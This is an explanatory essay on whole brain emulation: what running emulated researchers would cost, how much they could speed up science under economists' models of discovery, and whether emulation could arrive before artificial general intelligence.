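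An emulation's size offers some protection against theft for now. Copying 3.5 petabytes at 10 gigabits per second would take 32 days, long enough that someone might notice. The thief would also need tens of thousands of chips to run it, which governments and large technology companies have but ordinary criminals do not. Computers cheap enough to make emulations affordable would also remove this protection.

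Tampering could be harder to detect. A digital fingerprint can show whether someone has altered a saved file, but a running emulation changes all the time, so a changed fingerprint wouldn't be evidence of tampering. An attacker who controlled the computer could alter the emulated worker's synapses or give her false experimental results. He could also repeatedly restart a stolen copy from the same save, telling her a different lie each time until she revealed what he wanted.

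In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that the risks depend strongly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to computing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing time is easy to steal. They also think publishing the technology openly would make it safer if computers can be kept secure, but possibly more dangerous if they can't.

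### How many copies the hardware allows

An emulation that has lost some of her weaker synapses would need roughly 20,000 H100-class chips (the earlier calculation gave 25,000). One that keeps them all would need about 44,000. The forecast *AI 2027* implies the following world stocks of AI chips, in H100 equivalents.

| End of year | Chips worldwide | Emulations at 20,000 chips each | Emulations at 44,000 chips each |
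|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 900 | 410 |
| 2026 | 40 million | 2,000 | 910 |
| 2027 | 100 million | 5,000 | 2,300 |

These numbers apply only if emulations use every AI chip in the world. With 1 per cent of the 2026 stock, there would be between 9 and 20 emulations. Hanson's billion lawyers would need about 500,000 times the entire 2026 stock. The twenty teams of five chemists would need two million chips, or 5 per cent of the stock.

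Running emulations faster would help a little. If 2,000 emulations each ran five times as fast as a brain, they would do as much thinking as 10,000 people. But that speed would probably be hard to reach with the chips, and the world already has millions of researchers.

### What an hour of her work would cost

At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, so a subjective hour costs $40,000 at human speed and $8,000 at five times that speed. A senior specialist costs about $200 an hour, so the emulation costs 40 to 200 times as much. If the emulation needed sleep and leisure, each hour of work would cost even more.

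To close a 40-fold gap, the hardware cost must halve 5.3 times (log₂ 40). A 200-fold gap takes 7.6 halvings. How long this takes depends on which part of the hardware gets cheaper. If the rent for a chip stayed the same, the hardware trends that Zanichelli and colleagues report would halve the cost of processing speed every 1.3 years, but the cost of memory bandwidth only every 2.9 years.

| Case | Cost of a subjective hour | Halvings to reach $200 | Years at the rate for processing speed | Years at the rate for memory bandwidth |
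|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 chips, five times human speed | $8,000 | 5.3 | 7 | 16 |
| 20,000 chips, human speed | $40,000 | 7.6 | 10 | 23 |
| 44,000 chips, human speed | $88,000 | 8.8 | 11 | 26 |

The last column is probably the better guide, because storing and moving synapse data limits an emulation more than arithmetic does. Even those figures may be too optimistic, since newer chips usually rent for more. At the rough prices used earlier, replacing H100s with B300s would lower the cost by only 10 to 31 per cent, which is at most about half of one halving.

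A simpler brain model could shorten the wait. If one byte per synapse were enough, an emulation would fit on about 2,100 H100s and cost around $4,250 an hour at human speed. That cost would have to halve about 4.4 times to match the specialist's pay. An owner might also pay far more than $200 an hour for the right person. If an hour of the world's best catalysis chemist were worth $2,000, copying her would make sense 3.3 halvings sooner, at least for the first few copies.

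## How far faster and more numerous researchers would speed up science

If the price of an emulated chemist fell to what a human specialist earns, and laboratories ran thousands of copies of her, the effect on science would depend on how much extra research speeds up discovery. Economists have studied this question for decades, because the number of researchers has grown enormously since the 1930s while technology has not improved any faster.

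### The economists' equation for discovery

The standard equation appears in Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which economists usually measure by how much a country produces from a given amount of labour and machinery. S is the research force and α is a constant. The parallel research exponent, λ, measures how strongly the rate of discovery rises with the number of researchers. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, for example, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate the same researchers can achieve.

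λ is probably below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts research with ordinary production. A company that doubles its factories, workers and materials can at least make twice as many goods. Two research teams might write the same paper, and the second copy adds almost nothing. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists older estimates of λ, most of them between 0.1 and 0.5, with a few as high as 0.85. Several come from counts of patents, which treat a trivial invention and a great one alike.

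### How quickly ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues made the best-known estimate of β. For the whole US economy, they compared technology growth in each decade since the 1930s with that decade's research force. They calculated the research force by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the wages of college-educated men.

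In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues found that the research force had grown 23-fold while technology's growth rate had fallen by a little less than half. The growth each researcher produced had therefore fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5.3 per cent a year, while technology improved by about 1.5 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a β of 3.4 if λ is 1. At that rate of decline, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep technology growing at the same pace.

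*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the published estimate as slightly lower, at 3.1. In an online appendix, Bloom and colleagues tried two other ways of converting spending into researchers and got 2.5 and 2.6. So β is around 3 if doubling the researchers doubles the rate of discovery.

Erdil and colleagues (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that the US data do not show that more researchers caused technology to grow. Bloom and colleagues assumed this, and the estimate of β is reliable only if they were right. Someone who thought that US technology grew for other reasons could conclude from the same two lines on the graph that λ is close to zero.

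Bloom and colleagues measure the research force, S, by spending, so it includes laboratories and equipment as well as people. Adding a million emulated minds without adding laboratories or equipment would therefore not increase S a millionfold.

### A hundred times as many researchers

Suppose the research force suddenly grows a hundredfold and stays at its new size. If λ is 0.5, the rate of discovery rises tenfold, since 100^0.5 is 10. But each advance makes the next one harder, so growth falls back to its old pace once A^β has also risen tenfold. With β at 1.55, that happens when technology is 10^(1/1.55), or 4.4, times its starting level, slightly more than two doublings.

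The value of 1.55 is half of 3.1 because the estimate of β depends on λ. If extra researchers contribute less than economists thought, the huge increase in their number since the 1930s added less useful effort, so the difficulty of finding ideas must have risen more slowly to match the progress that occurred. MacAskill and Moorhouse give β as 2.4 when λ is three-quarters, which is close to three-quarters of 3.1. A lower λ therefore makes the initial jump smaller but the benefit fade more slowly. These effects nearly cancel, so growth returns to its old pace after about two doublings whatever λ is.

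λ does affect how long this takes. The table assumes that technology was growing by 1.5 per cent a year before the jump, so that it would have doubled in 46 years.

| λ | β | Immediate increase in the rate of discovery | First doubling takes | Second doubling takes | Growth is back to its old pace after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 3.2 times | 19 years | 33 years | 59 years |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 10 times | 8 years | 24 years | 39 years |
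| 1 | 3.1 | 100 times | 1.6 years | 14 years | 21 years |

Even in the middle row, people would see 46 years' worth of progress in 8 years, so a temporary speed-up could still change the world. But a hundredfold increase in researchers does not produce a hundredfold increase in technology, and growth would keep slowing after the point in the last column unless the research force kept growing.

Picking better researchers would also raise S only once. Jones hopes that countries will find "new Einsteins" among people whom poverty or discrimination has kept out of research, and copying one exceptional person would be a more direct way to get such researchers. If each copy were worth ten average researchers, S would be ten times higher for the same number of people. Jones makes a similar point about education, which can raise each researcher's productivity by some fixed amount but probably can't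 keep raising it forever.

Fields also differ widely from one another, which the national average does not show. The first estimate below is the published one, and the rest come from the 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues. The last column shows how far technology would advance before a hundredfold research force slowed to the old rate of progress.

| What researchers are improving | β, if λ is 1 | Total advance |
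|---|---|---|
| US economy | 3.1 | 4.4 times |
| Transistors on a chip | 0.2 | 10 billion times |
| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 | 1.9 to 2.8 times |
| Sales of US companies that do research | 1.1 | 66 times |

Chips have kept improving quickly because β is low and their makers were putting in 18 times as much research effort by 2014 as in the early 1970s. The ten-billionfold figure can't be right, because each transistor would have to be much smaller than an atom. The equation describes past progress and doesn't account for physical limits.

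### A few thousand emulations among nine million people

All these examples assume a research force far larger than emulation could supply on foreseeable hardware. UNESCO counted 7.8 million researchers in 2013. *How many people in the world do research and development?* describes this as an undercount. The figure is in full-time equivalents, so someone who spends half her working hours on research counts as half a researcher (Our World in Data, 2025). Nine million is a reasonable round number for today.

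All the AI chips that *AI 2027* forecasts for the end of 2027 could run about 5,000 emulations. At an optimistic five times human speed, they would do as much thinking as 25,000 people. They might also work longer hours. If they worked 12 hours every subjective day, as Hanson guesses, they would each work about 4,400 hours per subjective year instead of the usual 2,000. Together they would then match about 55,000 ordinary researchers, or 0.6 per cent of the world's research force. The rate of discovery would rise by 0.6 per cent if λ is 1 and by 0.3 per cent if λ is 0.5. If each emulation were as good as ten average researchers, the increase would be about 6 or 3 per cent.

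Doubling the world's research force this way would take about 820,000 emulations at five times human speed. At 20,000 chips each, they would need 16 billion chips, more than 160 times the number forecast for 2027.

Emulations could matter sooner in a small field. A hundred of them, working the same hours at the same speed, would do as much thinking as about 1,100 people. If only a thousand specialists worldwide work on some kind of catalyst, that would more than double the thinking done in the field. The emulations would cost about $35 billion a year at the hardware prices used earlier, and if they were all copies of one chemist, they would miss the same ideas.

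### What speed can do that numbers cannot

For some work, one emulation at five times human speed would be better than five people, though the comparison above treats them as equal. Suppose a proof has ten steps, each of which makes sense only after the one before it, and each takes a mathematician a month. An emulated mathematician at ten times human speed could finish the proof in one month, but ten human mathematicians couldn't, because nine of them would have nothing to work on. The emulation also doesn't duplicate anyone's work, so the losses that keep λ below 1 don't apply to her extra speed.

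But running her faster shortens only the part of the project that consists of thinking. Suppose thinking takes up a share f of the project, and she thinks s times faster. The project as a whole then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law and use it for programs that are only partly able to run in parallel.

| Share of the time spent thinking | At 5 times human speed | At 1,000 times human speed |
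|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times faster | 1.1 times faster |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 91 |

A chemist who needs ten rounds of work, each with a week of planning and a week of experiments, takes 20 weeks. If she plans at five times human speed, she takes 12 weeks. At 1,000 times human speed, she takes ten weeks and less than two hours, nearly all of it spent waiting for experiments. The much more expensive hardware needed for the higher speed would save only about two more weeks.

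The formula assumes that a faster researcher needs just as many experiments, which is questionable. With a subjective year to think between experiments, the chemist might work out which of her planned experiments she would learn nothing new from. If that cut the ten rounds to five, the project would take five weeks instead of ten. Copies could also design ten different experiments for the laboratory to run in the same week. The time saved depends on how often she could have predicted a failure, and in chemistry or biology many failures are surprises.

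### Mathematics, software, medicine and colliders

MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing about AI rather than emulations, expect abundant thinking to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology the most. They expect much smaller speedups in fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development.

A mathematician can do almost all her work in her head, and other emulations could check her proofs at the same speed. A programmer spends some of her time waiting for programs to run, and this share would grow as she thought faster.

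To learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, researchers have to follow patients for five years. If a drug takes 12 years to develop and three of those are spent thinking, even infinitely fast researchers would still need nine. Trials can enroll more patients or stop early when the results are clear, and better theories might help researchers choose better drugs to test, but patients would still age at the same rate.

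A field can add a great deal of research effort without visibly speeding up, as happened in drug research. Bloom and colleagues report in their appendix that research effort in the US drug industry grew ninefold from 1970, while the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend. This doesn't prove that clinical trials were the obstacle, since the easiest drugs may also have been found first.

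Particle physicists have to build a collider and then wait for rare events. Doubling the number of theorists doesn't change how many collisions the machine produces per second. While they wait, physicists could work on better theory or better ways of analysing the data they have. But some competing theories can only be told apart by new measurements.

Institutions also cause delays. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, a key American meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

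### Factories that build workers

So far we have assumed that the research force jumps once and then stops growing. Hanson argues that growth would be much faster because the research force would never need to stop expanding.

Today a country can use some of its output to build more machines, but it can't build more workers. Suppose output is proportional to K^0.3 × L^0.7, a common formula in which K is machines and L is workers. Doubling only the machines raises output by just 23 per cent, because each worker soon has more machines than she can use. Doubling both doubles output. If emulations do the work, factories can add workers by making the computers they run on, so the economy can repeatedly double its machines and workers together.

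The growth rate then depends on how quickly the machines and emulated workers can produce enough to pay for copies of themselves. Suppose $100 worth of machines and emulated workers produces $50 of output a year. If owners reinvest half of that output and 5 per cent of the equipment wears out each year, the economy grows by 25 − 5 = 20 per cent a year. If better technology doubles what the same equipment can produce, growth rises to 50 − 5 = 45 per cent. In this model, better technology raises the growth rate as well as the level of output.

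Hanson announced an early version of this model in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998) and applied it to "uploads or AIs". He concluded that growth rates could easily rise tenfold or more. In his later version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers at first do only the jobs where they have the biggest advantage, and human wages rise because people work with better machines. Eventually computers do most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices. In his example, growth rises from 4.3 per cent a year to roughly the rate at which computers were improving, 40 per cent a year. In *The Age of Em*, the economy grows much faster, doubling about every month.

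These forecasts are about economic output, not the speed of science. Hanson's early model takes the rate of technological progress as given. When a reader of the 1998 announcement suggested a model in which growth generates its own technology, Hanson replied that such models allow more variation in growth rates and that economists agree less about how to build them. He chose the more conventional kind to keep his assumptions conservative, which makes the result more impressive but leaves the link between economic growth and scientific discovery unexplained.

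The discovery equation can supply that link. When technology and the research force both grow at steady rates, technology grows λ/β times as fast as the research force, or about a third as fast. If the number of emulated researchers, and everything else they need, grew by 40 per cent a year, technology would eventually improve by about 13 per cent a year instead of 1.5, doubling in a little over five years. This time the faster growth would last, because the supply of researchers would grow fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

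Another reader, Joe Jenkins, asked whether the population of emulations could grow as fast as employers wanted. He thought people might object once they saw thousands of copies of themselves, although he conceded that one willing person might be enough. He also complained that the model seemed to assume slavery. Hanson answered that it didn't, and that the results were the same whether or not emulations owned themselves and kept their wages. His answer is fair as far as the size of the economy is concerned, but it doesn't address whether anyone should want to live in that economy.

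### What happens when something can't be copied

A more serious problem for the model is that factories can't make everything. If each emulation needed 20,000 chips and each chip used 700 watts, a million emulations would draw 14 terawatts, about four times the world's average electricity generation. Chips will use less power in future, and people can build more power stations. But research also needs land, suitable minerals, time for trials and regulators' approval, and some of these are much harder to expand.

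How much this matters depends on how easily other inputs can replace the scarce one. Suppose output rises with the 0.9 power of the quantity of inputs that factories can make, and the remaining input is fixed. The economy in the earlier example first grows at 20 per cent a year. By the time it has a thousand times as much equipment, each dollar of equipment produces half as much, and growth has slowed to 7.5 per cent. Growth stops only when there is about ten million times as much equipment as at the start, so such a limit would still allow a transformation larger than the industrial revolution.

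But under this formula, the owners can make up for the shortage by using more of something else, such as labour in place of energy. In research there may be no substitute. If the only way to learn whether a drug is safe is to test it on patients, extra chemists can't make up for a lack of patients.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 1 or more, enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, output has a ceiling. To see how high the ceiling is, let T be the amount of thinking and E the amount of experiment, both starting at 1 and equally important:

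output = (½T^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Now keep E fixed and let T grow without limit.

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Maximum increase in output |
|---|---|
| 1 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.25 | 1.26 times |

At σ = 0.5, this formula is the same as the one for thinking time with f = 0.5. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers AI research at σ = 0.83, with unlimited AI researchers and a fixed amount of computing, and calculates a maximum of about 30 times the current pace. So whether emulation would produce a thirtyfold increase or a negligible one depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for most sciences.

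Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the same reasoning to whole economies. They take it from the economist William Baumol, who noticed that industries with slow productivity growth come to account for a larger share of costs. They argue that growth may depend on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". If thinking became almost free, a growing share of research budgets would go to experiments, and a further fall in the price of thinking would hardly matter.

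Emulations would also build laboratory equipment, as a defender of Hanson's model could point out, so E wouldn't stay fixed for long in fields that need mostly machines. The argument is much less convincing for research that depends on a five-year trial or on a decision that voters want human officials to make.

### A test from programming

AI coding tools offer a way to check these ideas, because they have greatly reduced the effort needed for one kind of intellectual work, writing code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who started using an AI tool with developers from the same calendar week a year earlier who had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks.

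The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete a line as the programmer types, agents that edit code alongside her, and agents that work on their own.

| What the developers produced | Amount compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits, or saved sets of changes | 2.8 times |
| Requests to add changes to a project | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
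| Releases | 1.3 times |

Each stage needs some human work that the tools didn't replace. Someone has to decide what to build, review the changes and make sure the finished program is fit for release. Demirer and colleagues estimate a very low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, between what the AI produces and the human effort at the next stage. If the thinking-time formula applied, a 17-fold speedup in writing code that raised releases 1.3-fold would suggest that writing code had been only about a quarter of the job.

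They also looked at four large app stores. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase. Many of the extra apps may have been bad, or users may not have found them yet. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

This evidence has limits. Developers chose when to start using the tools, so the matching may not have removed every difference between them and the comparison group. Demirer and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which AI agents made experienced developers 19 per cent less productive, although other studies found gains of 35 to 40 per cent. Their own study measured quality only indirectly and mostly left out software that companies use internally. Companies have also had little time to reorganise around the newest tools, so the effect on releases might be larger over a longer period.

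Emulations would remove some of the bottlenecks that Demirer and colleagues found. An emulated programmer could do everything a human programmer does at a desk, so she could choose a project, write it, review it and release it, all at the same speed. If reviewing were the slowest stage, the owner could assign more copies to it, preferably copies of a different person. So an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort is probably too low for a team made up entirely of emulations. It's a better guide to the early years, when a few expensive emulations would work among human colleagues who had to check and approve their work.

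The app stores are a closer match, because human users would still have 24 hours in a day however fast emulated programmers worked. A new mathematical method might need only emulated readers, but a treatment needs patients, a crop needs a growing season, and both need people willing to trust the result. Coding tools have made code easier to produce without removing those limits, and emulation wouldn't remove most of them either.

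### Whether the gains would feed on themselves

Better technology could also produce more researchers. If emulated engineers design cheaper chips, the same budget pays for more emulated engineers, who design still cheaper chips. Whether this process accelerates on its own depends on how many engineers each drop in chip prices adds, and how much further those engineers can lower prices.

With β/λ at 3.1, each 1 per cent improvement in technology makes further progress harder, so the research force has to grow by 3.1 per cent to keep up. The loop accelerates if the improvement enlarges the research force by more than that, and fades if by less. That is a high threshold for the economy as a whole. For transistor density, where β is 0.2, the threshold is only 0.2 per cent, so the loop looks much easier to sustain. But memory and communication limit emulations more than transistor counts do, transistors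 can't shrink for ever, and each round of improvement has to wait for a new chip factory.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to AI systems that help develop better AI. It multiplies the strengths of the links around each loop to see whether progress accelerates. It separates narrow gains, such as doing well on tests of AI research, from broader gains in economically valuable work. Its rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, although they seem to be getting stronger.

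An emulation loop would start at a disadvantage to AI, whose developers can release a better program and run it the same day on the chips they already have. An emulation has to stay faithful to a particular brain, so its owner has less freedom to change how it works. Most of the improvement would have to come from cheaper hardware or more efficient ways of running the same model. A large efficiency gain, such as one from a simpler model of the synapse that kept the chemist's memories and her ability to learn, would spread to every copy at once. But each such gain would require finding another detail of the brain that an emulation can do without.

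## Whether emulation could arrive before artificial general intelligence

A working emulation of a person would be a machine with human-level abilities, so emulation can't literally arrive before human-level machine intelligence. The fifth premise of the argument for faster science therefore concerns whether emulation would arrive before designed AI.

*Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, gives one test of which comes first. Emulation does if someone simulates a person's connectome and gets a "functioning, lasting, sane" emulated human before anyone builds another digital system that equals people at most or all core mental abilities. The "lasting" condition is stricter than what expert forecasts of emulation generally require. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that those forecasts generally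 mean simulating a brain for a few seconds, which would be no use to a laboratory.

### Why emulation once looked likely to come first

Hanson's *The Age of Em* assumes that emulations arrive within roughly the next century and that nobody has built AGI by then. If companies could already rent AGI systems that did the same work, few would pay for copies of people, and the book's economy of competing copies would probably never develop.

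This was a reasonable guess when Hanson was writing, because engineers could aim to copy an existing brain without a theory of intelligence. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) listed the technologies it needed: a scanner, a way to turn the scan into a model, a computer to run the model, and a simulated body and environment. Nobody had a comparable list for AGI. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) noted that predictions about AI had a poor record.

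However, language models turned out to be another way to get ability without understanding it. Their developers had no theory of intelligence; they trained large networks on enormous amounts of text and tested what came out. In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons compares these systems to aeroplanes, which fly without copying a bird's feathers or muscles. Developers could also sell each partly capable model while they worked on the next, whereas it's hard to think who would buy a partial emulation of a chemist's brain.

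### Forecasts for emulation

Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, used a computer to generate 100,000 possible futures at random. In each one, emulation arrives as soon as the hardware, the scanner and the neuroscience are all available.

For hardware, the program picks a level of biological detail, usually close to level 5, and a budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It then extrapolates from past computer prices to find the year when that budget buys enough computing. For scanning and neuroscience, it picks a year within the next three decades when serious research begins. Scanning takes about ten years from then, give or take ten, and the time for neuroscience varies much more. If one simulated future has affordable hardware in 2048, a working scanner in 2042 and a good enough brain model in 2055, emulation arrives in 2055, when the last of the three is ready.

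Among the futures in which emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4 per cent fell before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of cases, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. In a fifth of all the futures, computers never became good enough. When Sandberg used a different set of historical computer prices, that share rose to 51 per cent, but the median date moved only to 2059.

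Sandberg warns that the results mostly reflect his own guesses, and two of those guesses now look too optimistic. He assumed that computers would have enough storage years before they had enough processing speed, but memory and data links now look like the harder problem. He also assumed that industrial-scale research could begin at any time from 2014 to 2044. If it still hasn't begun in 2026, the average starting date moves from 2029 to 2035, which delays emulation in every scenario where scanning or neuroscience was the last requirement to be met.

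The neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues expected a longer wait. They gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of each species. The medians were:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

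Respondents had to choose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, so the human median could easily be off by a decade or more. They also know more about brains than about chips or research budgets. But only 10.3 per cent of them gave human emulation less than a 10 per cent chance of ever happening.

Schons is more hopeful and thinks researchers could emulate an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly, in three to eight years. If that works, he expects a first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the costs could easily be ten times higher, with the mouse emulation coming ten years later and the human one 20 to 50 years later, possibly in the 2090s. The mouse date already looks hard to meet, since the McGovern Institute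 reports that researchers expect to need another 10 to 15 years just to map a mouse brain.

Schons also expects the first human emulation to be generic, because modellers will have to combine data from many brains. A generic emulation would not have any particular person's education, so a laboratory that wanted a chemist would have to teach it chemistry, which would be possible only if the emulation could learn.

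In October 2025, the 173 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full* (2019) put the date at November 2073.

### People and money

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 5,000 people work on anything close to emulation, including those in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software, and that about a tenth of them work on it directly. MxSchons GmbH's *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary from the company that coordinated their report, puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years, or 1 per cent of the budget of the US National Institutes of Health. The total depends heavily on what counts as basic neuroscience and could be several times higher. The summary estimates that emulation gets tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI gets hundreds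 of billions.

### Forecasts for AGI

AGI forecasts also differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median date is 2050 according to the experts and 2047 according to superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The survey's strict definition of AGI requires AI to do better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

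OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a narrower and much earlier target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company reports that, by its own measurements, it already has an automated "research intern", which works under human direction and does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A company's target is weaker evidence than a forecast, and a system that can do AI research might still be unable to do many other jobs.

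Independent evidence is mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. AI has gone further in mathematics. With *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. Mathematics is also one of the fields that emulated researchers would speed up most.

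In Metaculus's July 2026 list of AGI questions, forecasters expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten.

### How long emulations might have to themselves

The table compares the emulation forecasts with an early and a late date for AGI, taking "the late 2040s" as 2048.

| Forecast for human emulation | If AGI arrives in 2032 | If AGI arrives in 2050 |
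|---|---|---|
| Schons, 2048 | 16 years after AGI | 2 years before AGI |
| Sandberg, 2064 | 32 years after | 14 years after |
| Metaculus, 2073 | 41 years after | 23 years after |
| Surveyed neuroscientists, 2125 | 93 years after | 75 years after |

Only one combination of forecasts has emulation arriving before AGI, by two years. That combination uses the most optimistic emulation forecast, which is for a generic brain.

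The forecasts are more uncertain than single dates suggest. The expert panel's figures imply about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 per cent). Sandberg's model gives emulation about a 20 per cent chance overall of arriving by 2053. If the two are independent, there is roughly a 12 per cent chance (20 per cent of 60 per cent) that emulation will exist in 2053 and AGI won't. Continuing the calculation through the rest of the century, with straight lines between the known points, gives emulation about a one in three chance of coming first.

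By contrast, in October 2025 the 434 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) gave emulation a 1 per cent chance of arriving first. Part of the difference is that the question closes in 2060 if neither emulation nor AGI has arrived, so it doesn't count cases where emulation comes first after that. Most of the rest comes from different expectations about when AGI will arrive.

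One in three is probably much too high an estimate to use when judging whether emulation would speed up science. Sandberg's dates have slipped, and the panel's definition of AGI requires AI to beat top professionals in every kind of desk work. AI could take over most research years before it met that standard. Emulations that arrived in between would come before AGI by the panel's definition, but there would be few research jobs left for them.

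A short period could matter if emulations were cheap from the start. If memory bandwidth keeps improving at the same rate, an hour of emulated work could cost about as much as an hour of a human specialist's work by 2049. In Sandberg's model, $1 million runs at most one emulation at first if hardware is the last requirement to be met, but it might run thousands or more if neuroscience is the last. Even so, two years is not long to test an emulation's learning over many months, scan some experienced scientists and put their copies to work.

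### If AI development stopped

A halt to AI development would give emulation more time, but the halt would need to last decades. If governments stopped AI progress in 2028, they would have to maintain the halt for 20 years to reach Schons's date and 36 years to reach Sandberg's median.

| Chance that the halt collapses in a given year | Chance it lasts 20 years | Chance it lasts 36 years |
|---|---|---|
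| 5% | 36% | 16% |
| 10% | 12% | 2% |

Emulation would also need exemptions from the halt. Governments would probably enforce the halt by restricting large clusters of AI chips, and a human emulation needs one. A rule against human-level digital minds might also cover emulated ones unless it included an exception.

The memo also considers a halt that starts later, once AI can do most of the scientific work but before anyone makes it much more capable. Emulation might then take only about a year, but a halt with a one in twelve chance of collapsing each month would have only about a 35 per cent chance of lasting that long. The memo gives a guess of 10 per cent for the chance that countries would agree to such a halt, assuming emulations would help make AI safer.

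AI progress might also stall without a political decision. Carboncopies presents an argument that it is likely to slow after this decade, because AI companies can't keep increasing their spending and hiring so quickly once most of the best technical people work for them. If the slowdown came before AGI, emulation might have several decades to catch up, though with less help from AI.

Even without AGI, emulation might not come soon. Traders in Manifold's market *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053* put the chance at 38 per cent. The market uses play money and has had very little trading, so the number is weak evidence. One commenter who had published papers on emulation wrote that he had become much more pessimistic that it would arrive before AGI.

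### If brain research had AI's budget

If Schons's estimates are right, his whole programme, from the fruit fly to the human, would cost less than a year's funding for AI, and a rich government or technology company could afford it. He thinks about $100 million would be enough for the first stage. MxSchons GmbH's *Press & Media* suggests that a faithful emulation of a fly, small fish or bee could be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars at most.

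The money would be difficult to spend quickly. The memo estimates that $1 billion would be 10 to 50 times what the world now spends on emulation in a year. The field has fewer than 500 specialists, so it would first have to train people and build laboratories, which takes years. According to the memo, the money would probably have almost no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away.

Money also helps some steps more than others. Twice as many microscopes can scan a brain in about half the time, but scanning was the last obstacle in only 8 per cent of Sandberg's futures. Money helps less with finding the learning rules, because researchers don't yet know how many weeks-long experiments they need. The memo's author agrees that hundreds of billions of dollars would bring emulation meaningfully closer, but doubts that anyone will spend that much before AGI exists.

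### If AI speeds up brain research

AI already does much of the work of tracing neurons, and better software could make emulation arrive sooner. Schons doubts that such gains will multiply across the whole project, because it has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue. Better software does not make chemicals soak into a brain faster, and much of the necessary skill comes from years of laboratory practice.

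Suppose half of the 22 years between 2026 and Schons's date is desk work, such as analysing images and fitting models, and half is laboratory work. If AI made the desk work ten times faster, the project would take about 12 years and finish in 2038. That would be six years after AGI if AGI arrived in 2032, but 12 years before it if AGI arrived in 2050.

However, an AI able to do all this desk work might already be AGI, or close to it, because the work includes choosing experiments, inventing learning rules and finding out why an emulated mouse has started behaving oddly. A system that could do this for neuroscience could probably do much of a chemist's desk work too. The AI tools most likely to bring emulation forward by a decade are therefore also the most likely to make emulated researchers unnecessary.

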